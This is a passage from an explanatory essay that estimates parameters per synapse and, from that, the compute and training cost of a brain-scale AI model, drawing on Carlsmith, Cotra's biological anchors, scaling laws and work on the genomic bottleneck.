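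Recordings of real activity suggest simpler neurons. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, analysed data from several species and brain regions and found that a neuron's dependence on each input separately could explain most of the variation in its firing, without any special effect of combinations. Such a model is equivalent to a single artificial unit with one weight per input. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a dendrite may be able to do complicated things under random stimulation but rarely do them in a living animal. The exchange rate should mainly reflect what neurons do in practice, so Lynn's result is a reason to stay close to one parameter per synapse.

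### Comparing the retina with vision programs

A larger piece of nervous tissue might give a better comparison, if we know what the tissue does. The retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, is a popular choice because one of its functions is detecting edges, which computers can also do. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with the edge-detection programs of his day to estimate the computing power of a whole brain. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, later compared the retina or visual cortex with networks trained to recognize images.

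Both comparisons are mainly about computing power, so they give little direct information about parameters. *Parameter vs Synapse?* also objects that Moravec's programs were the wrong comparison. Programmers understand edge detection well enough to write compact code for it, and a network that has to learn it may need far more computation. The largest models at the time of the post had about 10 billion parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a retina, yet they already ran on more powerful computers than Moravec had thought human-level AI would need. At one parameter per synapse, his estimate would therefore be more than a million times too low.

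The post suggests asking instead how many parameters a learned network needs to do what a retina does. It notes that the first few layers of an image-recognition network seem to detect edges in a similar way. A rough calculation shows why the answer is hard to settle. A typical first layer might have 64 filters, each covering a patch of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 64 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 9,408 weights. Against 10 billion synapses, that is about a million synapses per parameter.

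But the network uses the same 9,408 weights at every position in the image, while a retina needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Counting the weights again at each of a million positions gives 9.4 billion, or almost exactly one per synapse. The close match is luck, since the filters and positions are only illustrative and a retina does more than detect edges. Still, the same comparison can give one synapse per weight or a million, depending on whether the weights are counted at every position or only once.

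Outside the eye, too, a brain that needs the same operation in many places has to build or learn it separately in each one, while an artificial network can reuse one set of parameters. To that extent, a model could match the brain with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

### Why a synapse may be worth less than a parameter

Noise is the most obvious disadvantage of a synapse. A computer reads the same value from a parameter every time, but a synapse often fails to release any of its chemical when a pulse arrives, so a single pulse cannot convey 4.7 bits about the synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many pulses it would take to average out this randomness and reach the precision they had seen in the spines. A synapse that releases its chemical one time in ten would need 1,306 pulses, or about 22 minutes at one pulse per second. One that releases it half the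 time would need 145 pulses, or a little over two minutes.

One commenter on *Parameter vs Synapse?* goes further, arguing that any detail too small to affect when the next neuron fires has no effect, so one bit per synapse might be more than enough. This seems too pessimistic, because a neuron adds up many inputs and random errors partly cancel in the sum, so a small difference in average strength can still matter. Bartol and colleagues also suggest that the randomness may save energy, or may help learning as dropout does in artificial networks. Dropout randomly switches off part of the network at each training step to stop it from relying too much on particular details.

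Redundancy is probably a bigger problem for the estimate. The figure of 4.7 bits came from pairs of spines, which were useful because both spines were nearly the same size. That similarity also means the second spine adds almost no information, so the pair stores about 4.7 bits rather than 9.4. Bartol and colleagues note that certain large cells in the cortex have four to eight connections between the same two neurons. If five connections hold copies of one strength, each is worth a fifth as much. Lynn's analysis likewise found that the neural code is highly redundant. Many neurons carry overlapping information, which makes the code robust to damage.

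A network's capacity is useful only if learning can fill it, and the brain may have no learning rule as effective as backpropagation. *Parameter vs Synapse?* mentions that artificial networks built to communicate in pulses, as neurons do, perform much worse than ordinary ones, which may mean that a synapse is worth less than a parameter. But the pulse-based networks could also perform worse because engineers have not found the brain's learning method.

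Another reason for doubt is that an adult brain has probably never been as full as a language model in a memorization experiment, where the model goes over the same facts hundreds or thousands of times until no more will fit. Filling 10^14 synapses with 4.7 bits each by the age of 30 would mean storing about 500,000 bits every second, day and night. The eyes may take in that much, but people forget nearly all of what they see.

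### A range for the exchange rate

The table converts the reference value of 10^14 synapses under different assumptions. All the rows based on storage use 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Assumption | Parameters per synapse | Parameters in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength only, 1.9 bits, five synapses sharing one value | 0.1 | 1 × 10^13 |
| Strength only, 1.9 bits | 0.5 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Strength only, 4.7 bits | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
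| Strength (4.7 bits) and 4 address bits | 2.4 | 2.4 × 10^14 |
| Imitation of one neuron, Spieler and colleagues | 6 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Strength (4.7 bits) and 23 address bits | 8 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Strength (4.7 bits) and 34 address bits | 11 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

A range of 0.1 to 10 parameters per synapse covers nearly all of these estimates. It leaves out the first imitation network's 7,200 parameters per input, because a network a thousand times smaller did the same job. It also leaves out the retina's ratio of a million synapses per parameter, which depends on repeating one simple operation across an image. There is no reason to think most of the cortex is so repetitive.

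The biggest uncertainty within the range is how much of the wiring counts as memory. The estimate should be closer to 10 parameters per synapse if the brain stores much of what it knows in which cells connect, and below 1 if the connections are mostly accidental or groups of synapses hold copies of the same value. The number of bits each parameter can store matters less, but if better training raised it from 3.6 towards the limit of 16, every estimate based on storage would fall by up to a factor of four.

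One parameter per synapse is a reasonable middle value, though the main evidence for it is that it could be too high or too low by about the same factor. The worked estimate therefore uses 10^14 parameters, with 10^13 and 10^15 as the low and high cases.

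## Turning a parameter count into computing power and training cost

Each run of a model with 10^14 parameters takes computation, and training it takes far more. Estimates of the computation needed to run it usually start from how much the brain does each second.

### How much computation a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, and Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, drew on his results. His main method counts the pulses, or spikes, that arrive at synapses and gives each one a cost. It multiplies three numbers:

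1. Synapses in the brain: 10^14 to 10^15.
2. Spikes arriving at each synapse per second: 0.1 to 1.
3. FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one spike: 1 to 100.

The low values give 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s. The high values give 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

Some earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but each spike uses energy, and the brain's supply is limited. Carlsmith gives most weight to a 2003 calculation by Lennie, which puts the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but the recording methods tend to pick up the most active cells.

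At the low figure of one FLOP, a computer handles each spike by adding the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron. The high figure of 100 is enough to model more detail, such as how a spike's effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds.

The method counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

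Modeling when each neuron fires also takes computing power. A very simple model needs roughly 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. A more realistic model, which tracks the currents through the cell's membrane, needs about a hundred times as much. Networks that imitate single neurons in detail, like the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained, can need 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

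Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, and less than 10% likely that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He was estimating how much would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. If a bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build one like it, but a better design might use fewer.

### Running a model of the reference size

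The running cost of an artificial network follows more directly from its size. Each time an ordinary network processes an input, it does about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. One such run from input to output is a forward pass. A language model makes one forward pass for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. People read about four words per second, or roughly five tokens, so a model with 10^14 parameters that kept up with a human reader would need:

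10^14 parameters × 2 FLOP × 5 passes per second = 10^15 FLOP/s

This is the same as Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, though the exact match is luck. If the model wrote at the speed of a good typist, a little over one word per second, it would need about a third as much computing power.

In 2020, one V100, a chip widely used for AI, performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Ten of them would have been fast enough but wouldn't have had enough memory. At two bytes each, 10^14 parameters take up 200 terabytes, and a V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, so storing the model would have taken more than 6,000 chips. Carlsmith deliberately left memory out of his estimate and warned that it's often the bottleneck. He cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program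 recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

### How Cotra arrived at 3 × 10^14 parameters

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the brain's computing rate, which she estimated at about 10^15 FLOP/s. She multiplied this by ten to allow for less efficient designs, which gave 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She then asked how many parameters a network with that computing rate would normally have.

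Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and Cotra expected a human-speed model to make between 0.1 and 10 passes per second. Each parameter would therefore account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, which allows anything from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra favoured the lower half of this range, since a model with fewer parameters needs less training data and developers would try to save on it. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second:

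10^16 / 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

She noted that this was slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The two calculations share some of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Suppose a brain has S synapses, each synapse receives r spikes per second, and each spike costs c FLOP. The brain does S × r × c FLOP/s, and Cotra's model does ten times as much. One of her reasons for expecting 0.1 to 10 passes per second was that a synapse receives about 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and a parameter might do a similar job. If the model uses each parameter r times per second, at c FLOP each time, the number of parameters is:

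(10 × S × r × c) / (r × c) = 10 × S

The firing rate and the computation per spike cancel out, leaving the synapse count times Cotra's allowance for inefficiency, so the result had to depend on the synapse count. If the brain had twice as many synapses, Carlsmith's method would give twice the computing rate, and Cotra's parameter count would double too.

Her other reasons don't depend on synapses. People speak at about 2.5 words per second and read at about four, so a language model would need a few passes per second to keep up. Human reaction times are about a quarter of a second, or a tenth of a second for fighter pilots and the best video game players, which suggests 4 to 10 passes per second. The number of FLOP per parameter comes from existing networks. The agreement is therefore some evidence that the synapse anchor is roughly in proportion to the brain's computing rate.

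It is weak evidence, though, because Cotra chose her value from a range spanning four orders of magnitude, and without the tenfold allowance she would have got 3 × 10^13.

### The formula for training cost

One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Cotra calculated the training cost of a transformative model as:

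training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the running cost in FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. One stretch of experience of this length counts as one sample.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α determine how many samples a model of that size needs. Cotra's worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

If α is 0.8, a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 (10^0.8) times as many training samples. Each sample also takes about ten times as much computation, so training takes about 63 times as much computation in total.

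Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, because people take hours to get good at a new game:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Her printed calculation uses 10^11 as the parameter count, but her result is only consistent with 3 billion parameters. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, training this model would have cost $200 million. She thought the cost might explain why nobody had trained one.

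For a transformative model, F is 10^16 and P is 3 × 10^14, so the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or about two per parameter. For each horizon, the table compares a calculation using the middle value with Cotra's median.

| Horizon | Range of H | Middle value of H | Formula at middle values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
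| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Cotra's medians are lower because she combined a range of possible values for each term, which doesn't always give the same answer as multiplying the middle values. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists slightly different medians, 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one.

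### How long the horizon has to be

The horizon, H, affects the result more than any other term in the formula. Lengthening it from one second to one year multiplies the computation needed for training by about 30 million, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

Her main argument for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. It might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models is the better learner. But a developer may be able to avoid such long trials. Human supervisors can reward actions they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them to make a complicated decision.

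Some tasks need a shorter horizon than their length suggests. A match of Dota 2, a team battle game, takes about 20 minutes by Cotra's figures, but OpenAI's program reached a strong level with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its weaker long-range strategy didn't matter much.

A real training run would probably mix horizons, and even a small share of long-horizon samples can dominate the average. If 1% of the samples take a year and the rest take a second, the average is 3.7 days. In another of Cotra's models, the number of samples falls steadily as the horizon grows, and the average horizon can range from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, depending on how fast the number falls.

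In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and gets rewards for what works. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton and colleagues studied the effect of the horizon, which is how far ahead the model has to look. They varied the horizon in a toy task based on images of handwritten digits. The number of samples needed had a fixed part, which depended only on the task, and a part that grew in proportion to the horizon.

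Suppose a task needs a million samples whatever the horizon, plus 1,000 for each step the learner has to look ahead. Going from 10 steps to 100 raises the total from 1.01 million to 1.1 million, or 9%, whereas Cotra's formula would multiply the training compute by ten. The toy task probably understates the effect of a longer horizon, because it didn't make rewards rarer as the horizon grew. In real work that takes a year, useful feedback may be rare as well as late.

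### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind changed the usual estimate of how much data a language model needs. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that developers had been making models larger without giving them enough data, and that parameters and tokens should increase in equal proportion as the computing budget grows. In Cotra's formula, that would make α about 1 instead of 0.8.

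The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. For the reference model, the rule gives:

10^14 parameters × 20 = 2 × 10^15 tokens

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Two are for the forward pass, and four are for working out how each parameter should change. The total is:

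6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP

Because the amount of training data grows in proportion to the parameter count, the training cost grows with the square of the parameter count. The table gives the result for the low, reference and high cases.

| Parameters | Running cost at 5 tokens per second | Training tokens | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^14 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
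| 10^14 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 10^15 | 10^16 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP |

Using 1.7 × 10^14 parameters, in line with the best synapse count, would almost triple the reference cost, to 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

These totals assume that the model gets useful feedback on every token. At five tokens per second, 2 × 10^15 tokens correspond to 4 × 10^14 subjective seconds. Cotra's formula gives 2.7 × 10^14 samples for a model of this size, so the token rule implies a horizon of about 1.5 seconds per sample, near the bottom of her short range. If the model also had to learn from feedback that takes hours or months, the cost could be much higher.

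Even the reference model would take far more computing power to train than any model so far. PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to Epoch AI, so the reference model would take 480,000 times as much. It would take 2,400 times as much as xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training the reference model would have cost $12 trillion.

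The rule of 20 tokens per parameter may also fail at this scale. The largest model in the experiments behind it was about 6,000 times smaller than the reference model, and nobody has checked whether that ratio is still the best for a model this large.

### The data gap between people and models

A person learns from far fewer than 2 × 10^15 tokens. Cotra allows about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to grow up and become fully productive. Someone who read five tokens per second nonstop for that long would read 5 × 10^9 tokens. The reference model needs 400,000 times as many, which would take about 13 million years to read at the same rate.

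Existing models have a smaller version of the same problem. Cotra, assuming a slightly slower reader, estimated that GPT-3's training data would take about 3,000 years to read. Yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, and OpenAI's Dota program on 7,000. Professional players usually train for a few years.

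The size of the gap depends on what counts as data. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day would take in about 500 million tokens by the age of 32, and the gap would be a factor of about four million. But language is only a small part of experience, because people also see, touch and move things. If each second of experience counted as 1,000 tokens, the gap would fall to a factor of 2,000.

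The token rule also overstates how much data a model strictly needs. It gives the combination of parameters and data that reaches a given result with the least computation, assuming that data is plentiful. A developer short of data could train a larger model on less text, or repeat the same text several times, but either would take more computation.

None of this clearly closes the gap between how much experience a brain gets and how much data a model needs under the rule. A brain with 10^14 synapses that lives for 10^9 seconds has one second of experience for every 100,000 synapses, while a model trained by the rule gets 20 tokens for every parameter. People may have a better learning method, or they may need less data because they inherit part of what a model has to learn. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses will learn from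 as little experience as a brain does.

### What changed after 2022

Both the formula and the token rule describe a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design instead, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many smaller subnetworks, called experts. Cotra mentioned an early example, Google's GShard, as an exception to her assumption about FLOP per parameter. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (5.5%) for each token.

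A model that uses only some of its parameters on each forward pass is closer to how a brain works. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a synapse would be active in only 2% to 20% of the passes of a model that makes five per second. For the synapse anchor, the total number of parameters is the better match for the number of synapses, because parameters that are idle on a given pass still store what the model has learned. The running cost depends mostly on the parameters in use.

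If the reference model used 5% of its parameters for each token, running it would take 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, although it would still need 200 terabytes of memory. The training compute is harder to work out because the token rule could apply to all the parameters or only to those used for each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would take 6 × 10^28 FLOP if all the parameters count, or 3 × 10^27 (1/400 of the original total) if only those in use count. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter in the model and 400 per parameter in use.

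Developers also train small models for longer than the token rule calls for. The rule minimizes the cost of training a model to a given level, but a company that expects millions of users also has to pay to run it. A smaller model trained on more text can cost less overall. At 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the reference budget of 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP is enough to train a model with only about 3 × 10^13 parameters. If the model had to have 10^14 parameters, training would take ten times as much computing power.

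Better training methods reduce the computing power needed. If training became three times as efficient every year, about the 200% annual gain Astral Codex Ten cites, four years of progress after 2022 would cut the reference estimate by a factor of 81, to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Part of that progress may come from the changes above, so applying every reduction separately could count some of them twice. The gains were also measured on much smaller models.

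Reinforcement learning makes the horizon important again because an agent learning a long task may get very little feedback, whereas pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, gives feedback on every token. In the setup of *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, the agent receives a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a series of actions. *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a forum post, attributes most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to more pretraining, and the step from GPT-4 to o1, an OpenAI model built for reasoning, to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

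*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests giving each training stage its own horizon and adding up the compute, but does not test the idea. Suppose the reference model, after pretraining, attempts a billion tasks that take 100,000 tokens each, or about five and a half hours at reading speed. Producing and learning from each token takes about eight FLOP per parameter, so this stage uses 8 × 10^28 FLOP, about 7% as much as pretraining. If each task instead takes 10 million tokens, or about 23 days, the stage uses 8 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as pretraining.

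Developers might not need a billion attempts at such long tasks. *Elastic Horizon* proposes matching the length of an agent's attempts to its competence instead of always allowing the maximum, which would save computation while the agent is still failing early. But if the most important skills only show up in work that takes weeks, we can infer little about the cost of training from the parameter count alone.

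## How much of the brain's wiring the genome can specify

If people need little experience because they inherit part of what a model has to learn, most of that inheritance must come through the genome. The genome holds little information compared with the brain, which limits how much evolution could have stored there. This limit is easy to calculate, but people often draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

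### The size of the genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. At two bits each, that makes:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits = 7.75 × 10^8 bytes

This is 775 megabytes. The size is often mistakenly given as 3 gigabytes, which is how much space the genome takes up as a text file. Computers normally use eight bits per character of text, enough to distinguish 256 characters, but DNA has only four letters, so two bits per letter are enough.

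Another figure, about 1.5 gigabytes, includes both copies of the genome that most cells carry, one from each parent. The copies are nearly identical. If they differ at one letter in a thousand, a list of the differences takes about 5 megabytes, so the second copy adds less than 1% more information.

Much of the genome may do nothing useful. One estimate is that 8.2% of it, or 64 megabytes, has stayed similar across mammals because natural selection removed harmful mutations. ENCODE, a large research project, found biochemical activity of some kind in 80.4% of the genome, or 623 megabytes, but this activity can include proteins attaching to DNA without any benefit to the animal. The lower estimate therefore suits this purpose better, although it can miss DNA that became useful only recently. Even 64 megabytes is probably too much for the brain alone, because the same DNA also guides the growth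 of the rest of the body.

At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of 10^14 synapses take 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 59 terabytes:

4.7 × 10^14 / 6.2 × 10^9 ≈ 76,000

The whole genome is therefore about 76,000 times too small to list the synapse strengths, and the 8.2% is about 920,000 times too small. At the lowest estimate, 1.9 bits per synapse, the whole genome is still 31,000 times too small.

The neuroscientist Alexei Koulakov gives a larger gap in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. He puts the capacity of the cortex at 280 terabytes, which would need 400,000-fold compression to fit in the genome. His figure works out to about 22 bits for each of 10^14 synapses, roughly enough to specify a partner anywhere in the cortex. The figure is probably too high, because each fibre can reach only some of the cells.

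The genomes of very simple animals are large enough to specify all their wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table showing which neurons connect to which has 302 × 302 yes-or-no entries, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, some 2,000 times as much. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has almost 300 million times as many neurons.

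### Where the rest of the detail comes from

Some writers on AI forums conclude from this gap that about 99.9% of what people know, in the sense of how their synapses are set, is learned. The gap does rule out a genome that lists every synapse. A genome that contained only synapse strengths could set 1.3 billion of them, or one in 76,000. But wiring detail that the genome doesn't list may come from short rules that produce a lot of regular structure, or from chance during development, as well as from learning.

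Shuvaev and colleagues mention a rule that connects each cell to its four nearest neighbours. In a sheet of a million cells, this makes four million connections. Listing each connection's target would take 20 bits each, or 10 megabytes in total. The rule can be written in fewer than 50 bytes of text, and the same text would also describe the wiring of a sheet of a billion cells.

Real cortex is less regular, but distance still affects which neurons connect. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* builds model networks from distance-based rules. It cites an anatomical argument by Braitenberg and Schüz that neighbouring pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, connect with a probability between 0.63 and 0.87. It also notes that measurements of local wiring have varied widely and that researchers disagree about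 them.

A rule based on probabilities leaves the details to chance. Suppose each neuron has 1,000 cells within reach and connects to each of them with a probability of 10%. The rule takes a few bytes, but recording which of the many possible sets of connections a neuron formed takes about 469 bits. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, that adds up to 7.5 × 10^12 bits, about 1,200 times what the genome can hold. Even before learning anything, a brain wired this way would contain far more detail than its genome.

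Chance plays a part in real wiring. According to *Brain wiring economics, network organisation and population-level genomics*, its sources include the way cells edit their genetic messages and the number of molecules that steer growing fibres. This randomness may be useful. In the paper's simulations, settings associated with a higher genetic propensity for cognitive ability produced networks that were more random and more efficient overall. The effect was small, and it came from a model of growth rather than observations of growing brains.

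The gap is also between what the genome contains and what the synapses could contain. If many synapses follow the same rule or hold copies of one value, the brain actually contains less than 59 terabytes. And the number of bits is a poor measure of importance. An inborn setting that makes pain unpleasant may take very little DNA, and fewer bits than the memory of one street, yet it affects what an animal learns throughout its life.

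Some of the detail in the brain's wiring clearly comes from experience. People with nearly the same genome speak different languages and know different streets, so the genome cannot contain this knowledge. The arithmetic doesn't show what share of the synapses this knowledge takes up, or how well the brain would work without it.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, accepts that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, but his conclusion is almost the opposite of the forum authors'. He argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour depends on circuits that are present at birth, and that evolution had to compress the instructions for these circuits to fit the genome. He calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

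Zador's argument starts from how little time animals have to learn. One network for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months to get as many. Other researchers think children learn mainly from unlabelled experience, which is much more plentiful. Zador allows for this but doubts it is enough, because many animals function well within 10^5 or 10^6 seconds of birth (about one to twelve days).

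Natural selection can also favour inborn ability. Zador compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If their adult levels are the same, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the month and each generation takes less time. Selection favours learning when it leads to a higher adult level, especially in a changing environment. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each animal has to learn where its local fruit trees are.

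The limited space may also improve what the genome stores. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious next number is 10, but a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all four points and then predict 42. Researchers call this mistake overfitting. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't bend to fit an arbitrary continuation. A constraint that discourages overfitting is called a regularizer, and a small genome might act as one by leaving room for general wiring rules but not for the accidents of one ancestor's surroundings.

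This argument is stronger for spiders and mice than for human reasoning. Zador calls humans an outlier because they stay immature for so long, though he says human brains don't seem to use any basic principle that mouse brains lack, so the same inherited foundation may support both. But he also says that innate and learned abilities work together, with evolution supplying a scaffold and experience filling it in. How much of human ability depends on the scaffold is still an open question.

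### A small network that generates a large one

Five years later, Shuvaev, Zador, Koulakov and a colleague tested the idea in artificial networks. They used a large network to perform a task and a small one to represent the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of zeros and ones. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces all the large network's weights.

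The training goes round in a loop:

1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximations.
4. Repeat, 500 times in the image experiments.

At the end, Shuvaev and colleagues generated a fresh large network and tested it before it had any training of its own.

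The labels can stay short even when the network is large. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of neurons that can have different labels, as Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022) explain in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. Ten digits are enough for 1,024 neurons, and 34 would be enough for the 16 billion neurons of the cortex. So a small network could in principle generate a brain-sized one, though short labels don't guarantee that the larger network would work well.

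The first task was to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The second, harder task, CIFAR-10, was to sort small colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats and cars. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on both. The table shows the accuracy of the generated networks on new images before any training. After full training, the large networks reached about 98% on digits and 89% on photographs.

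| Task | Parameters in the large network | Parameters in the small network | Compression | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% |

The second row is a counterexample to the forum authors' inference. The large network gets 79% of the digits right without any training of its own, and all its detail comes from 613 numbers and the labels. By the forum authors' reasoning, 99.9% of the large network would have to be learned, because the small network has only 0.1% as many parameters.

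Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights to check whether their arrangement mattered. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the small network had captured more than the typical size of a weight. But the shuffled network learned faster than an ordinary random one, which suggests that the sizes alone help somewhat.

The generated networks had a head start, but they didn't learn faster. On the photographs, a generated network that began at 76% improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had been trained to 76%. This matters for the data gap between people and models because a head start saves only the training needed to reach the starting level, while a better way of learning would reduce the experience needed for every later task.

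Results on new tasks were mixed. Networks generated for digits learned to recognize pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than networks with random weights, as though they first had to unlearn the digits. Going from photographs to house numbers worked much better. After one pass through the house-number data, a network already trained on photographs reached a level that an ordinary network took about 20 passes to reach. A network generated from 92 times fewer parameters did as well as the one trained on photographs.

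The benefit depended on which layers Shuvaev and colleagues transferred. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while the uncompressed version took 4.8. But transferring the last two layers made learning slower than training from scratch. The early layers seem to contain features useful for many kinds of image, and the last layers are specific to the old categories.

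Compression also worked on tasks where a program learns from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed 492-fold started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one, and this remained true up to about 3,500-fold compression. Results were similar in Space Invaders.

In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards as fast as possible. With ordinary training, it often learned odd solutions, such as tumbling or sliding on its back. With networks compressed about fivefold, it ran normally from the first attempt. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted within several hundred attempts, much faster than uncompressed networks that had learned the odd solutions. This fits Zador's idea that the bottleneck acts as a regularizer, but the cheetah's network had only 6,092 parameters.

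### Evolving wiring rules instead of weights

Barabási and Beynon (2021) had already tried a method closer to how neurons choose their partners, in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Shuvaev and colleagues train a small network to reproduce weights found by ordinary training, while Barabási's method requires all the weights to come from a small set of rules about genes.

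Each neuron in the model has some level of activity for each gene, and a table gives the effect of every pair of genes on a connection. Suppose that gene 1 in the sending cell and gene 2 in the receiving cell add 0.5 to the strength of a connection, and that gene 1 in both cells subtracts 0.5. Neuron A has gene 1 fully active and gene 2 switched off. Neuron C has gene 1 active at a level of 0.2 and gene 2 fully active. The strength of the connection from A to C is then:

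1 × 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

In matrix form, the weights are W = X O Xᵀ, where X holds the gene activity of each neuron and O holds the effects of the gene pairs. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts X and O but never changes an individual weight directly. The revised X and O then generate the next network, which is how Barabási and Beynon represent evolution acting on development.

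This saved little space in its basic form. A single-layer network for recognizing digits has 7,840 weights and reaches 93% accuracy with ordinary training. With five genes, the rules used half as many parameters and reached just over 80% accuracy. Reaching 93% took nine genes and 90% as many parameters as the original network, mainly because the rules still stored every neuron's gene activity separately.

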